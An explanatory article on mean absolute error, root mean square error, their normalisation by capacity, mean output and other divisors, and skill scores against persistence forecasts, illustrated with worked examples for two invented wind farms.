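# Normalised MAE and RMSE, and skill scores against a reference forecast

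## What do mean absolute error and root mean square error measure?

Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean square error (RMSE) are two standard ways to summarise in one number how far a series of forecasts typically lay from what happened. Grid operators apply them to forecasts of wind and solar power, weather services to temperature, and retailers to sales. Both are in the same units as the quantity being forecast, so a wind farm's error is in megawatts (MW) and a shop's is in boxes or euros. This is convenient for a single wind farm but inconvenient for comparing a large farm with a small one.

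To deal with this problem, some forecasters divide the MAE or RMSE by a measure of the farm's size, such as its installed capacity (its maximum rated output). The result is a normalised error, nMAE or nRMSE. Others divide the MAE or RMSE by the error of a very simple forecast for the same place and hours. One minus that ratio is a skill score, the fraction of the simple forecast's error that the better forecast removes.

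Forecasters have shifted from RMSE towards MAE. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (Botchkarev, 2018) compares four surveys of forecasting practice. The figure for RMSE and its square, the mean square error, fell from 34% in 1982 to 9% in 2007, while the figure for MAE rose from 18% to 36%. The surveys asked different people different questions, so only the rough direction of these changes is informative.

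### Observations, forecasts and errors

An observation is a measured value, and a forecast is a prediction of that value. The lead time is the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it is for, so a forecast issued at noon for three o'clock has a lead time of three hours. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, call this the "horizon" and distinguish two ways of collecting forecasts to score. A forecaster can forecast one, two and three hours ahead from a single starting time, or start again every hour and always forecast the same number of hours ahead.

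The error is the forecast minus the observation. If the forecast is 44 MW and the farm delivers 40 MW, the error is +4 MW, an over-forecast. Many authors, including Hyndman and Koehler, subtract the forecast from the observation instead. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, traces that convention to statistics and machine learning, where an observation is often written as the model *plus* an error. MAE and RMSE are the same under both conventions, but the sign of the bias flips, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

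Observations have errors too. The World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research says that forecasters mostly ignore these errors, "rightly or wrongly", and thinks this does little harm as long as they are much smaller than the forecast errors. The *Metrics* page of the Solar Forecast Arbiter, a framework for evaluating solar forecasts, describes a crude remedy in which a user can set a "deadband", a percentage of the observation within which any forecast error counts as zero.

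Forecasts are often compared with two simple ones, persistence and climatology. Persistence repeats the last measured value, and forecasters use it especially for very short lead times, according to the Glossary of Meteorology's *persistence forecast* entry. Climatology always predicts the long-term average for the place.

Forecasters conventionally score a model on data they did not use to fit it. They choose the model's parameters to make the errors on the fitting data small, so a score on those same data looks better than the model's later performance will. Messner, Pinson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Wind Power Forecasts*, fitted their models to the first 10,000 hourly values from an Australian wind farm and scored them on the remaining 6,789.

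### Two sites, four hours

The table covers two invented wind farms, site A with a capacity of 100 MW and site B with a capacity of 10 MW. Each gets a new one-hour-ahead forecast every hour. In the hour before the table begins, A delivered 60 MW and B delivered 2.5 MW, so these are the persistence forecasts for hour 1. All values are in MW.

| Site | Hour | Observation | Forecast | Error | Persistence forecast | Persistence error |
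|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50 | 40 | −10 | 60 | +10 |
| A | 2 | 40 | 44 | +4 | 50 | +10 |
| A | 3 | 20 | 26 | +6 | 40 | +20 |
| A | 4 | 10 | 20 | +10 | 20 | +10 |
| B | 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| B | 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.2 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| B | 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.5 | 1.0 | +0.9 |
| B | 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.2 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The record covers only four hours so that readers can check the calculations by hand. Judging a forecast would require a much longer record.

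The obvious summary is the plain average of the errors, which forecasters call the bias. With N forecasts and errors e₁, e₂, … up to e_N:

Bias = (1/N) Σ eᵢ

At site A the four errors add up to +10 MW, so the bias is +2.5 MW and the forecasts are slightly too high on average. At site B the bias is +0.1 MW.

Bias is a poor guide to accuracy because errors of opposite sign cancel. Messner and colleagues plot two forecasts of the same wind power series, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first has almost no correlation with the observations (below 0.02) but gets the average nearly right, so its bias is 0.01. The second follows every rise and fall perfectly but is always 0.2 too low, so its bias is −0.2. The first has the smaller bias even though it is useless and the second needs only a constant added to it. Messner and colleagues therefore treat low bias more as a requirement for a forecast than as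 a measure of its quality.

### The three formulas

To stop the cancelling, one can either drop the signs or square the errors.

MAE = (1/N) Σ |eᵢ|

MSE = (1/N) Σ eᵢ²

RMSE = √MSE

At site A the absolute errors are 10, 4, 6 and 10 MW, so the MAE is 30/4 = 7.5 MW. Their squares are 100, 16, 36 and 100, so the mean square error (MSE) is 252/4 = 63 and the RMSE is √63 = 7.94 MW. At site B the absolute errors add up to 1.4 and their squares to 0.58, so the MAE is 1.4/4 = 0.35 MW and the RMSE is √(0.58/4) = 0.38 MW.

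Taking the square root of the MSE puts the error back in the units of the forecast. An MSE for site A is 63 square megawatts, which is hard to picture, and the MSE of a sales forecast in dollars would be in squared dollars. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, points out that taking the root doesn't change the ranking of the models, since the smaller MSE always has the smaller root.

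Squaring gives larger errors more weight. The two 10 MW errors at site A make up 67% of the sum of absolute errors (20 of 30 MW) and 79% of the sum of squared errors (200 of 252 MW²). The difference in weight is much larger with an outlier. *Error measures* has an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months and the forecast is always 11. Every error is one unit, so MAE, MSE and RMSE all equal 1. If one month's demand changes from 10 to 20, the MAE rises to 1.8, the MSE to 9 and the RMSE to 3.

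### Splitting the squared error

The MSE has a property that makes it handy for diagnosis: it separates exactly into a part due to bias and a part due to scatter. Write each error as the bias b plus whatever is left over, eᵢ = b + dᵢ. The leftovers dᵢ average zero, by the definition of b. Squaring gives

eᵢ² = b² + 2b·dᵢ + dᵢ²

and when one averages over all N forecasts the middle term vanishes, because the dᵢ average zero. What remains is

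MSE = bias² + variance of the errors

where the variance is the average of the dᵢ² (dividing by N, not the N − 1 of many statistics packages). The Solar Forecast Arbiter page has the same identity under other names: the square root of the variance part is the "centred" RMSE, the one left after removing the bias.

For site A, the mean square error of 63 MW² is the sum of the squared mean error, 6.25 MW², and the variance of the errors, 56.75 MW². Most of the error is therefore scatter, which a constant correction cannot remove. Lowering every forecast by 2.5 MW would reduce the RMSE only from 7.94 to 7.53 MW. Even this small gain is optimistic, because the 2.5 MW was calculated from the same four hours, and a real correction would have to be calculated from earlier ones.

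Persistence at site A is the opposite case. Its errors are +10, +10, +20 and +10 MW, so the bias is 12.5 MW and the mean square error splits into squared bias and error variance as 175 = 156.25 + 18.75. Bias accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the total because A's output fell in every hour, and a forecast that repeats the previous value is too high whenever output falls. The large bias also depends on the record being short. At a lead time of one step, the persistence errors add up to the starting value minus the final one, here 60 − 10 = 50 MW, whatever happens in between. Over a year, that sum still cannot exceed the site's capacity, but it is divided by thousands of forecasts, so the bias almost disappears.

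MAE cannot be split this neatly. However, *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (Brassington, 2017) shows that both MAE and RMSE approach the size of the bias as the bias grows.

### Why the RMSE is never the smaller one

In every example so far the RMSE is at least as large as the MAE. That always holds, and the proof is the split above with one substitution. Apply it to the absolute errors |eᵢ| instead of the errors. Their mean is the MAE, and their squares are the same as the squares of the errors, so, as Brassington writes it,

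RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

A variance cannot be negative, so the RMSE cannot be lower than the MAE, and the two are equal only when all the errors have the same size. For site A the sum is 56.25 + 6.75 = 63. The rule applies only to a single set of errors with equal weights, as *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) states, so one paper's RMSE at one farm can easily be lower than another paper's MAE elsewhere.

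There is a ceiling too. Square the sum of the absolute errors and the result contains every eᵢ² plus a lot of cross-products, none of them negative. So Σ eᵢ² is at most (Σ |eᵢ|)², which is (N × MAE)². Divide by N and take the root:

MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ √N × MAE

With four forecasts and an MAE of 7.5 MW, the RMSE must lie between 7.5 and 15 MW. It is 7.5 MW if all four errors are 7.5 MW in size, and 15 MW if three forecasts are perfect and the fourth misses by 30 MW. Site A's errors are fairly even, ranging from 4 to 10 MW, so its RMSE of 7.94 MW is near the minimum.

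For unbiased, normally distributed errors, Brassington gives MAE ≈ √(2/π) × RMSE, so the RMSE is about 1.25 times the MAE. A much higher RMSE over a reasonably large number of forecasts is a sign that a few large errors account for much of the total error.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether this sensitivity is a virtue. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, object that the RMSE does not measure average error, because it varies with the spread of the error sizes and with √N as well as with the MAE. They are right about the spread, which enters the RMSE exactly as given by Brassington's identity. Their remark about N is easier to misread, because the RMSE's ceiling rises with √N but the RMSE itself need not. If site A's four hours are repeated to make eight, the ceiling rises from 15 to 21.2 MW while the RMSE stays at 7.94 MW.

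In a 2017 Eos article with Scott Robeson, the same two authors gave a better reason to expect a larger RMSE from a longer record or a wider area: it is more likely to contain outliers. They also estimated monthly rainfall at stations across South America, using only the surrounding stations for each estimate, and compared the estimates with the measurements. The RMSE exceeded the MAE by an amount that varied erratically, and by more at some stations near the equator, where rainfall is heavier and more variable, so someone who knew only the RMSE could not have worked out the MAE.

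They concluded that scientists should stop reporting the RMSE as an average error. Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argued against avoiding it, and Hodson later held that neither measure is inherently better, since the right one depends on how the errors are distributed. To interpret the numbers, it is probably sensible to ask for both, because the MAE and RMSE of the same forecasts together give the spread of the error sizes, which neither gives alone. At site A, that spread is √6.75, or about 2.6 MW.

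### What the megawatts leave open

The same arithmetic for persistence completes the example, again in MW:

| | Bias | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, forecast | +2.5 | 7.5 | 7.94 |
| Site A, persistence | +12.5 | 12.5 | 13.23 |
| Site B, forecast | +0.1 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Site B, persistence | +0.4 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

These figures are easy to use for comparing forecasts at the same site. A's forecast had smaller errors than persistence over the same four hours, and so did B's. The figures are nearly useless for comparing one site with the other. B's MAE is less than a twentieth of A's, but B is a small farm and its output was low that afternoon, never above 2 MW. A forecast of zero for every hour at B would have had errors of −2.0, −1.0, −0.1 and −0.9 MW, giving an MAE of 1.0 MW, still less than a seventh of A's 7.5 MW.

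*Error measures* makes the same point with sales. An MAE of 15 units is excellent for a product that sells about 2,000 a month and very poor for one that sells 30. Some weather is also easier to forecast, as the verification working group notes, so a forecaster in a calm place may get small errors without much effort. B's smaller errors in MW therefore don't show that B has the better forecast. To find out, one has to divide the errors by something, such as capacity, mean output or the error of persistence.

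## What should an error be divided by to compare sites?

Which site appears to have better forecasts can depend on whether the error is divided by capacity or by average output. Site A's MAE of 7.5 MW is 7.5% of its 100 MW capacity, and site B's 0.35 MW is 3.5% of its 10 MW, so B's forecasts look about twice as good. But A delivered 30 MW on average over the four hours and B only 1 MW. As a share of average output, A's error is 25% and B's is 35%, so A's forecasts look better. Both calculations are correct, but they rank the sites differently because A delivered 30% of its capacity on average and B only 10%.

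### Seven divisors

For any divisor D, nMAE = MAE/D and nRMSE = RMSE/D. The table gives the usual choices of D for the two sites, in MW. The N observations are y, and their mean is ȳ.

| Divisor | Formula | Site A | Site B | nMAE, A | nMAE, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | C | 100 | 10 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Highest observation | max y | 50 | 2.0 | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Range | max y − min y | 40 | 1.9 | 18.8% | 18.4% |
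| Output-weighted mean | Σy² / Σy | 38.3 | 1.46 | 19.6% | 24.1% |
| Root mean square | √(Σy² / N) | 33.9 | 1.21 | 22.1% | 29.0% |
| Mean | Σy / N | 30 | 1.0 | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Standard deviation | √(Σ(y − ȳ)² / N) | 15.8 | 0.67 | 47.4% | 51.9% |

A's error is between 7.5% and 47.4% depending on the divisor, for the same forecasts in the same four hours. A has the lower error with five of the divisors, while B's is lower with capacity and slightly lower with range.

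Papers from 2025 and 2026 use all of these except the output-weighted mean. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) divides by capacity, while *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) divides by the highest value in the observed series. *NFISiS* (2025), on fuzzy-logic models for renewable energy, divides the RMSE by the range and, separately, by the standard deviation. A group of households has no rated output, so *Enhancing Collective Self-Consumption through Water Storage Heater Flexibility* (2026) divides its demand errors by the year's highest demand and its solar errors by installed peak capacity.

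Capacity has the advantage of staying the same whatever happens during the test. The other six divisors come from the observations, and the highest observation and the range depend on just one or two of them. Suppose B had a fifth hour in which it delivered 8 MW and the forecast was perfect. Its MAE would fall to 0.28 MW and its range would rise to 7.9 MW, so its nMAE (range) would drop from 18.4% to 3.5%. A single hour like this can matter a lot in a test of a week or two, but it matters less over a full year, because most wind farms have some hours near zero and some near full output, and the range ends up close to capacity.

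The root mean square of the observations depends on both their level and their variability. The mean of the squared observations equals the squared mean plus the variance, by the same algebra that splits the MSE into squared bias and variance. For A that is 1,150 = 900 + 250. *SolarBench* (2026), a benchmark for very short-term solar forecasts, divides by the root mean square because the mean reflects only the level of the output.

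The coefficient of determination, R², is 1 minus the square of the ratio of RMSE to standard deviation, which gives 0.75 for A and 0.68 for B. The standard deviation is the RMSE of a forecast that always predicts the period's mean, so dividing by it already compares the forecast with a simple reference.

All seven methods divide an average error by one number. Dividing each error by its own observation before averaging gives a different measure, the MAPE, which can become very large when observations are near zero.

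### The capacity factor links the two main choices

The capacity factor is average output divided by installed capacity, here 30% for A and 10% for B. Dividing the top and bottom of MAE/ȳ by C gives

nMAE (mean) = MAE / ȳ = (MAE / C) / (ȳ / C) = nMAE (capacity) / capacity factor

For A this is 7.5% / 0.30 = 25%, and for B it is 3.5% / 0.10 = 35%. The nRMSE follows the same rule. The ranking flips because B's error on capacity is 47% of A's, but its capacity factor is only 33% of A's. If B had the same error on capacity but a capacity factor above 14%, it would have stayed ahead on both measures.

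Forecasting zero for every hour is again a useful check, because its MAE always equals the mean output. Its nMAE (mean) is therefore 100% at every site, and its nMAE (capacity) equals the capacity factor, which is 30% at A and 10% at B. An error of 10% of capacity would be quite good at A but no better than forecasting zero at B, so readers need the capacity factor to interpret an error given as a share of capacity.

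Seasons have the same effect as sites. Suppose a solar plant has an MAE of 2% of capacity in December, when its capacity factor is 5%, and 4% in June, when its capacity factor is 20%. Relative to mean output, the error is 40% in December and 20% in June. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* gives this as a reason to divide by capacity, since low winter output makes errors relative to the mean look inflated. That is fair, but it is also fair to object that dividing by capacity makes December look easy to forecast mainly because the plant produces so little that month.

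For the same reason, fixed grades for a normalised error don't transfer well between sites. *Forecasting solar power output in Ibadan* (2025) reproduces a scale for nRMSE (mean) on which below 0.10 is "excellent", up to 0.20 "good", up to 0.30 "fair" and above that "poor". On that scale, A's 0.26 is fair and B's 0.38 is poor. If the scale were mistakenly applied to nRMSE (capacity), both would be rated excellent, at 0.08 and 0.04.

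### Night hours and the Hanford test

Solar forecasters also have to decide whether to include night hours. To find out how much this matters, Hoff, Perez and colleagues (2012), in *Reporting of Irradiance Model Relative Errors*, combined two measures of error (MAE and RMSE) with three divisors (the mean, the output-weighted mean and capacity) to get six definitions of "percent error". They compared satellite-derived estimates of hourly irradiance, the solar power falling on a square metre of ground, for Hanford, California, in 2010 with measurements from a high-quality ground station. For capacity, they used a nominal peak of 1,000 watts per square metre.

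The six definitions gave results from 1.5% to 17.0% for one year of data from one model. The lowest was MAE divided by capacity and the highest was RMSE divided by the mean, both with night hours included.

After dark the observation is zero and any sensible forecast is zero, so the error is zero too. Night hours therefore add nothing to the sum of absolute errors (S), the sum of squared errors (Q), Σy or Σy², and only increase N. Their effect on each measure depends on where N appears in its formula when written out in full. The third column of the table assumes that half of all hours are daylight, so counting the night doubles N.

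| Definition | Written out | Effect of counting the night | Hoff and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE / mean | S / Σy | none | 7 |
| RMSE / capacity | √(Q/N) / C | × 0.71 | 6 |
| MAE / capacity | S / (N·C) | × 0.50 | 5 |
| RMSE / mean | √(N·Q) / Σy | × 1.41 | 4 |
| RMSE / weighted mean | √(Q/N) · Σy / Σy² | × 0.71 | 3 |
| MAE / weighted mean | S·Σy / (N·Σy²) | × 0.50 | 3 |

MAE over the mean is unaffected because the MAE and the mean are both totals divided by N, and N cancels. The result is total absolute error as a share of total output, which at site A is 30 MWh of error for 120 MWh delivered. RMSE over the mean goes up because the RMSE falls only by a factor of the square root of 2, while the mean falls by half. By these factors, leaving out the night at Hanford would lower the 17.0% to about 12% and raise the 1.5% to about 3%. The gap between the definitions would still be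 about fourfold, down from elevenfold.

"Leaving out the night" is also vague. Hoff and colleagues ask whether night begins at 0, 0.1 or 1 watt per square metre, and note that the solar industry had no precise definition. They tried a range of cut-offs and found that as the cut-off rises, the three definitions based on MAE converge, and so do the three based on RMSE. This makes sense because the remaining hours are all bright, and for bright hours the mean, the weighted mean and the peak are nearly the same. At Hanford, hours below 250 watts per square metre supplied only 8% of the year's solar energy, so even a high cut-off discarded little of it.

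They gave each of the six definitions 0, 1 or 2 points on five criteria: common acceptance, simplicity, independence from night hours, independence from the cut-off, and resistance to outliers. MAE divided by the mean scored highest, with 7 points out of 10, and they recommended it as the standard. In a small experiment on outliers, adding four extreme values, about 0.1% of the data, raised the RMSE by 12% and the MAE by 4%. They also called RMSE divided by capacity desirable, because it is simple and the wind industry had already settled on dividing by capacity. *Reporting of irradiance modeling relative prediction errors* (Hoff, Perez and colleagues, 2013) is the journal version, published a year later.

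The recommendation depends on a small difference in scores. Hoff and colleagues call the scoring subjective, and they gave RMSE over capacity 2 points for common acceptance but MAE over capacity 0. With equal marks on that criterion, MAE over capacity would have tied for first place. More importantly, they set out to help people compare two forecasts at the *same* site, for the same lead time and averaging interval. The divisor is then the same for both forecasts, so it cannot change their order and only affects how easy the result is to read and reproduce. Between sites the divisor can change the order, as A and B show, and the Hanford test gives no evidence about which order is right.

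The best divisor probably depends on how the error will be used. Grid operators often think in shares of capacity. *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions* (Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues, 2019) describes a control area with about 40 wind farms whose operator originally held reserves of 10% to 30% of installed wind capacity, depending on the season. An error expressed as a share of capacity is easy to compare with those reserves. For someone who sells the energy, the mean is more natural, because nMAE (mean) is the number of megawatt-hours forecast wrongly for each megawatt-hour delivered. The argument for the mean based on night hours is weaker for wind, because wind farms also generate at night.

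### Which capacity?

An error divided by a solar plant's capacity depends on which capacity is used, because a plant usually has two ratings. The panels produce direct current (DC), and an inverter turns it into alternating current (AC) for the grid. Developers often install more panels than the inverter can handle at full sun, which makes the DC rating higher. For an invented plant with 130 MW of panels and a 100 MW inverter, an MAE of 5 MW is 3.8% of DC capacity and 5% of AC capacity. This difference is larger than many of the improvements that new models offer. *Nearest Neighbor Functional Curve Completion for Intraday Probabilistic Revisions of Renewable Generation* (2026), which covers wind and solar plants on a test grid for Texas, specifies the AC rating, but many papers specify only "installed capacity".

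Then there are plants that are partly out of service. *Evaluation Metrics for Wind Power Forecasts* (2022), a review of more than a hundred papers, gives formulas that divide each error by the capacity operating at that moment, Cᵢ, before averaging:

nMAE = (1/N) Σ |eᵢ| / Cᵢ

If half of site A's turbines had been out of service in hours 3 and 4, the four errors would be 10%, 4%, 12% and 20% of operating capacity, and the nMAE would be 11.5% instead of 7.5%. Whether the higher figure is fairer depends on whether the forecaster knew about the outage. Möhrlen and colleagues warn about undocumented outages and curtailment (orders to produce less than the wind would allow), because the score no longer measures the forecast's skill when output doesn't follow the weather. Changing the divisor doesn't fix this, so the evaluator has to find those hours and decide what to do with them.

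Fleets that grow during the test cause a similar problem. If a region grows steadily from 1,000 to 1,500 MW over a year while its MAE stays at 5% of installed capacity, its average MAE for the year is 62.5 MW. That is 6.3% of January's capacity but 4.2% of December's, so dividing by December's capacity makes the error look a third smaller for the same forecast. Dividing each error by the capacity installed at that time, then averaging, gives the correct 5%.

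Some public datasets come already scaled, so researchers can't choose the divisor, and sometimes the plant capacity is missing too. *State Transport Routing for Short-horizon Adaptation in Multi-horizon Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) tests a solar forecasting model on several datasets. One is already scaled and doesn't include the capacity of its three zones. Another has 137 series, each divided by its own standard deviation over the training period. The paper therefore warns readers not to interpret a score of 86.517% on that dataset as accuracy relative to plant capacity, and it compares errors only within each dataset.

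*What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* (2021) reviewed 180 papers on solar power and kept 66, excluding, among others, those that gave normalised errors without explaining the normalisation. It collected 1,136 error values from the remaining papers, most commonly errors divided by installed or peak capacity. Its main regression pools errors with different divisors into one variable without accounting for which divisor each paper used. It found that the average error fell from 35% in 2007 to under 8% in 2020. Some of that fall could come from a change in how authors normalised, for example if later papers divided by capacity more often.

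### Current guidance

There is still no binding international rule on the divisor. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has a technical report on renewable power forecasting that covers error evaluation, but it is informative only. In 2023 IEC experts and a forecasting group from IEA Wind, the International Energy Agency's wind research programme, began work on TS 63531, a specification for evaluating forecasts. *Status and Plan of SC8A WG2 Renewable Energy Power Prediction* (Wang, 2024) outlined a draft that covers data preparation, statistics and reporting, but does not set how accurate a forecast should be. A year later the drafters were presenting a first working draft, and Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues wrote in *IEC Standard for Renewable Energy Forecasting* that after more than 30 years the field still had no standard for evaluating its forecasts. The annual report for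 2025 by Draxl, Giebel and Möhrlen, *Forecasting for the Weather Driven Energy System*, lists the specification as continuing work and comparison across countries and forecast providers as one of its aims.

The main industry guideline is the second edition of IEA Wind's recommended practice, published as a book in November 2022 and available from the group's *Recommended Practice on Renewable Energy Forecast Solution Selection* page. The group is now updating it. The 2019 edition recommends a normalised MAE, among other measures, for forecasts that traders use, and states that no single measure is best for every purpose. The most recent advice linked to the group is in Yan and Li's *Standardized Error Evaluation and Decoupling Method for Wind Power Forecasting*, slides from December 2025 that describe an evaluation platform built with IEA Wind. The slides recommend the nMAE, the nRMSE and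 R² for overall error, and their formula for a model's fitting error divides by capacity.

*Evaluation Metrics for Wind Power Forecasts* recommends making the nMAE and nRMSE mandatory in papers on wind farms, along with a description of the normalisation, and prefers the farm's rated power as the divisor. Rated power is therefore the safer choice for wind. Describing the normalisation matters more than the choice of divisor, though, because a reader who knows the capacity factor can easily convert an error divided by rated power into one divided by mean output.

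### What no divisor removes

Dividing by size puts a large farm and a small one on the same scale, but it doesn't make them equally easy to forecast. Yan and Li ask whether it is fair to judge forecasts by metrics from different farms, and say that each farm has its own "accuracy ceiling", set by factors such as its wind and turbines. Part of the reason is that a turbine's output climbs steeply between the wind speed at which it starts and the speed at which it reaches full power, so a small error in the wind forecast becomes a large error in power. In one of their examples, 95% of measured outputs fell within a band 49 MW wide at wind speeds of 4 to 5 metres per second, and 87 MW wide at 6 to 7 metres per second. A farm that spends more time in the steep part will tend to have larger errors as a share of capacity, even with an equally good weather forecast.

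Size has an effect of its own, because errors at different places partly cancel. Take n farms of equal capacity whose errors are unbiased, with standard deviation σ as a share of capacity, and let the errors at any two farms have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of the n errors is σ²/n from the farms themselves plus (n − 1)ρσ²/n from the pairs. For the region as a whole, then,

nRMSE (capacity) = σ √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

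With 25 farms and σ = 15%, the regional error is 3% if the errors are independent (ρ = 0) and 7.2% if ρ = 0.2, and with ρ = 0.2 no number of farms can bring it below 6.7%. Independence is not a realistic assumption. Möhrlen and colleagues (2019) describe wind power errors as highly correlated across a whole market. In the small example of sites A and B, the errors have the same sign in all four hours, so nothing cancels, and the combined MAE of 7.85 MW is the sum of the two separate ones. Over a large area, errors normally still cancel to some extent, so a forecast for a whole country will usually have a lower nMAE (capacity) than a forecast for one farm without being any better.

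The same guide describes a study that compared six forecasting models at 29 wind farms in northern Germany, using RMSE on output already divided by rated power. The RMSE still varied so much between farms that only one model, a simple power curve, was significantly worse than the others. Möhrlen and colleagues attribute much of this variation to local conditions such as the number of turbines and the terrain. Subtracting one reference model's RMSE from each model's RMSE at the same farm removed part of the local effect, and two more models then turned out to be significantly worse than the reference.

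## How is improvement over a reference forecast calculated?

The German comparison of six wind power models subtracted a reference model's error from each model's error at each farm. A skill score instead divides by the reference's error, which also removes the units and the effect of farm size. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the UK Met Office use skill scores for headline results, and cites other users in economics, football and medicine.

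### The formula

Let S be the forecast's score on any measure, S_ref the reference's score on the same cases, and S_perfect the score of a perfect forecast. Then

skill = (S − S_ref) / (S_perfect − S_ref)

The denominator of the skill score is the gap between the reference forecast's score and a perfect score, and the numerator is the part of that gap that the forecast closes. The formula also works for measures where higher is better. If a rain forecast is correct on 90% of days and a reference forecast that always says "dry" is correct on 80%, the skill score is (90 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 50%.

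For the MAE, RMSE and MSE a perfect forecast scores zero. Writing E for the error, the formula becomes

skill = (E − E_ref) / (0 − E_ref) = 1 − E / E_ref

E / E_ref is the error ratio. At site A, persistence had an MAE of 12.5 MW and the forecast had 7.5 MW, so the error ratio is 0.6 and the skill is 40%. The forecast removed 5 of persistence's 12.5 MW. The other results with persistence as the reference are:

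| | MAE | RMSE | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, error ratio | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Site A, skill | 40% | 40% | 64% |
| Site B, error ratio | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Site B, skill | 56% | 54% | 79% |

B has the higher skill on all three measures, whereas its rank in the last section depended on the divisor. That dependence has gone because any common divisor D cancels out:

(E / D) / (E_ref / D) = E / E_ref

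The two MAEs at site A are 7.5% and 12.5% of capacity, or 25% and 41.7% of mean output. Their ratio is 0.6 either way, so the choice of normalisation doesn't affect the skill score. It also doesn't matter whether a solar plant's capacity is the AC or DC rating, or whether night hours are included, provided both forecasts are correct at night. A reader can therefore work out the skill score from a paper that gives the nRMSE of a model and of persistence, even if the paper never explains the normalisation.

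The divisor does not cancel out of the skill score when it changes from hour to hour. In the earlier example with half of A's turbines out of service for two hours, the forecast's error was 11.5% of operating capacity and persistence's would be 20%, which gives a skill of 42.5%. Measured by MAPE, the errors are 40% and 61%, which gives a skill of 35%.

### Why skill has no lower limit

MAE and RMSE cannot be negative, so skill cannot be more than 1, or 100%. Skill has no lower limit, because a forecast's error can be any number of times larger than the reference's. Twice the reference's error gives a skill of −100%, and six times gives −500%.

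*Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction* (2026) compares several ways of correcting forecasts of a storm's track. The track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre. At a lead time of zero, the uncorrected error averaged only 33.2 km, and one correction, labelled GBT, increased it by 145.1 km, a score of −436.3%. At 54 hours, the same correction reduced the uncorrected error of 183.7 km by 37.2 km, a score of 20.2%. The increase was about four times the reduction in kilometres but more than twenty times in per cent, because the reference error at lead time zero was so small. Reference errors close to zero cause worse problems, which a later section covers.

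Skill scores are also asymmetric. A forecast that halves the reference's error scores +50%, but one that doubles it scores −100%. If persistence were scored against the forecast at site A, it would get 1 − 12.5/7.5 = −67%, not −40%. This is one reason to be careful about averaging skill scores over sites.

A model with a negative skill score can still be useful. ECMWF runs an AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics-based one. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AIFS is substantially better than the physics-based model at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones, but tends to under-predict their strength. Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, describes the AIFS's intensity forecasts in the 2025 hurricane season as having essentially negative skill, worse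 than climatology. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a light correction for the single-run version of the model, which cut the intensity error to about a third in tests on 2025 storms. This means much of the error came from a consistent bias, which is much easier to correct than errors in a forecast that doesn't follow the observations at all.

### Converting between MSE skill and RMSE skill

The MSE is the square of the RMSE, so the MSE's error ratio is the square of the RMSE's error ratio. The RMSE's error ratio is 1 minus the RMSE skill. Therefore

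MSE skill = 1 − (1 − RMSE skill)²

RMSE skill = 1 − √(1 − MSE skill)

For site A this gives 1 − 0.6² = 64%. Some other values:

| RMSE skill | −20% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE skill | −44% | 9.75% | 19% | 36% | 64% | 96% |

For small improvements, the MSE skill is nearly double the RMSE skill. For a forecast worse than the reference, the MSE skill is more negative than the RMSE skill.

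Comparing an MSE skill score with an RMSE skill score can mislead. B has more skill than A on every measure in the first table, but comparing A's MSE skill of 64% with B's RMSE skill of 54% would suggest the opposite. This mistake is easy to make because both versions are in common use and many papers write just "skill score". The Python package climpred, which climate scientists use to evaluate predictions, includes the measure in the name of its "Mean Square Error Skill Score", which ranges from minus infinity to 1.

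MAE skill has no such conversion, because the relation depends on how uneven the errors are. Dividing one error ratio by the other gives

(1 − RMSE skill) / (1 − MAE skill) = (forecast's RMSE / MAE) / (reference's RMSE / MAE)

At site A, the RMSE is 1.058 times the MAE for both the forecast and persistence, so the skill is 40% by either measure. The two skills are equal only by coincidence, because the numbers are invented. At site B, the RMSE is 1.09 times the MAE for the forecast and 1.03 times for persistence. The forecast's errors are more uneven than those of persistence, so its skill is slightly lower by RMSE than by MAE.

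### Percentage points are not per cent

Suppose a new model raises the skill from 36% to 40%, a gain of four percentage points. The error ratio falls from 0.64 to 0.60, so the new model's error is 6.25% lower than the old model's (0.04/0.64), not 4% lower. The skill has risen by 11%, since 4 is 11% of 36. A paper can correctly report this as "an 11% improvement in skill", but many readers will take it to mean that errors fell by 11%.

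Four points are worth more near the top of the scale. Going from 90% to 94% cuts the error ratio from 0.10 to 0.06, a 40% reduction in error. In general,

reduction in error = (new skill − old skill) / (1 − old skill)

This is the original skill formula with the old model as the reference and 1 as the perfect score, so the 6.25% is the new model's skill against the old model. Successive improvements combine by multiplying the error ratios (0.64 × 0.9375 = 0.60), not by adding the skills.

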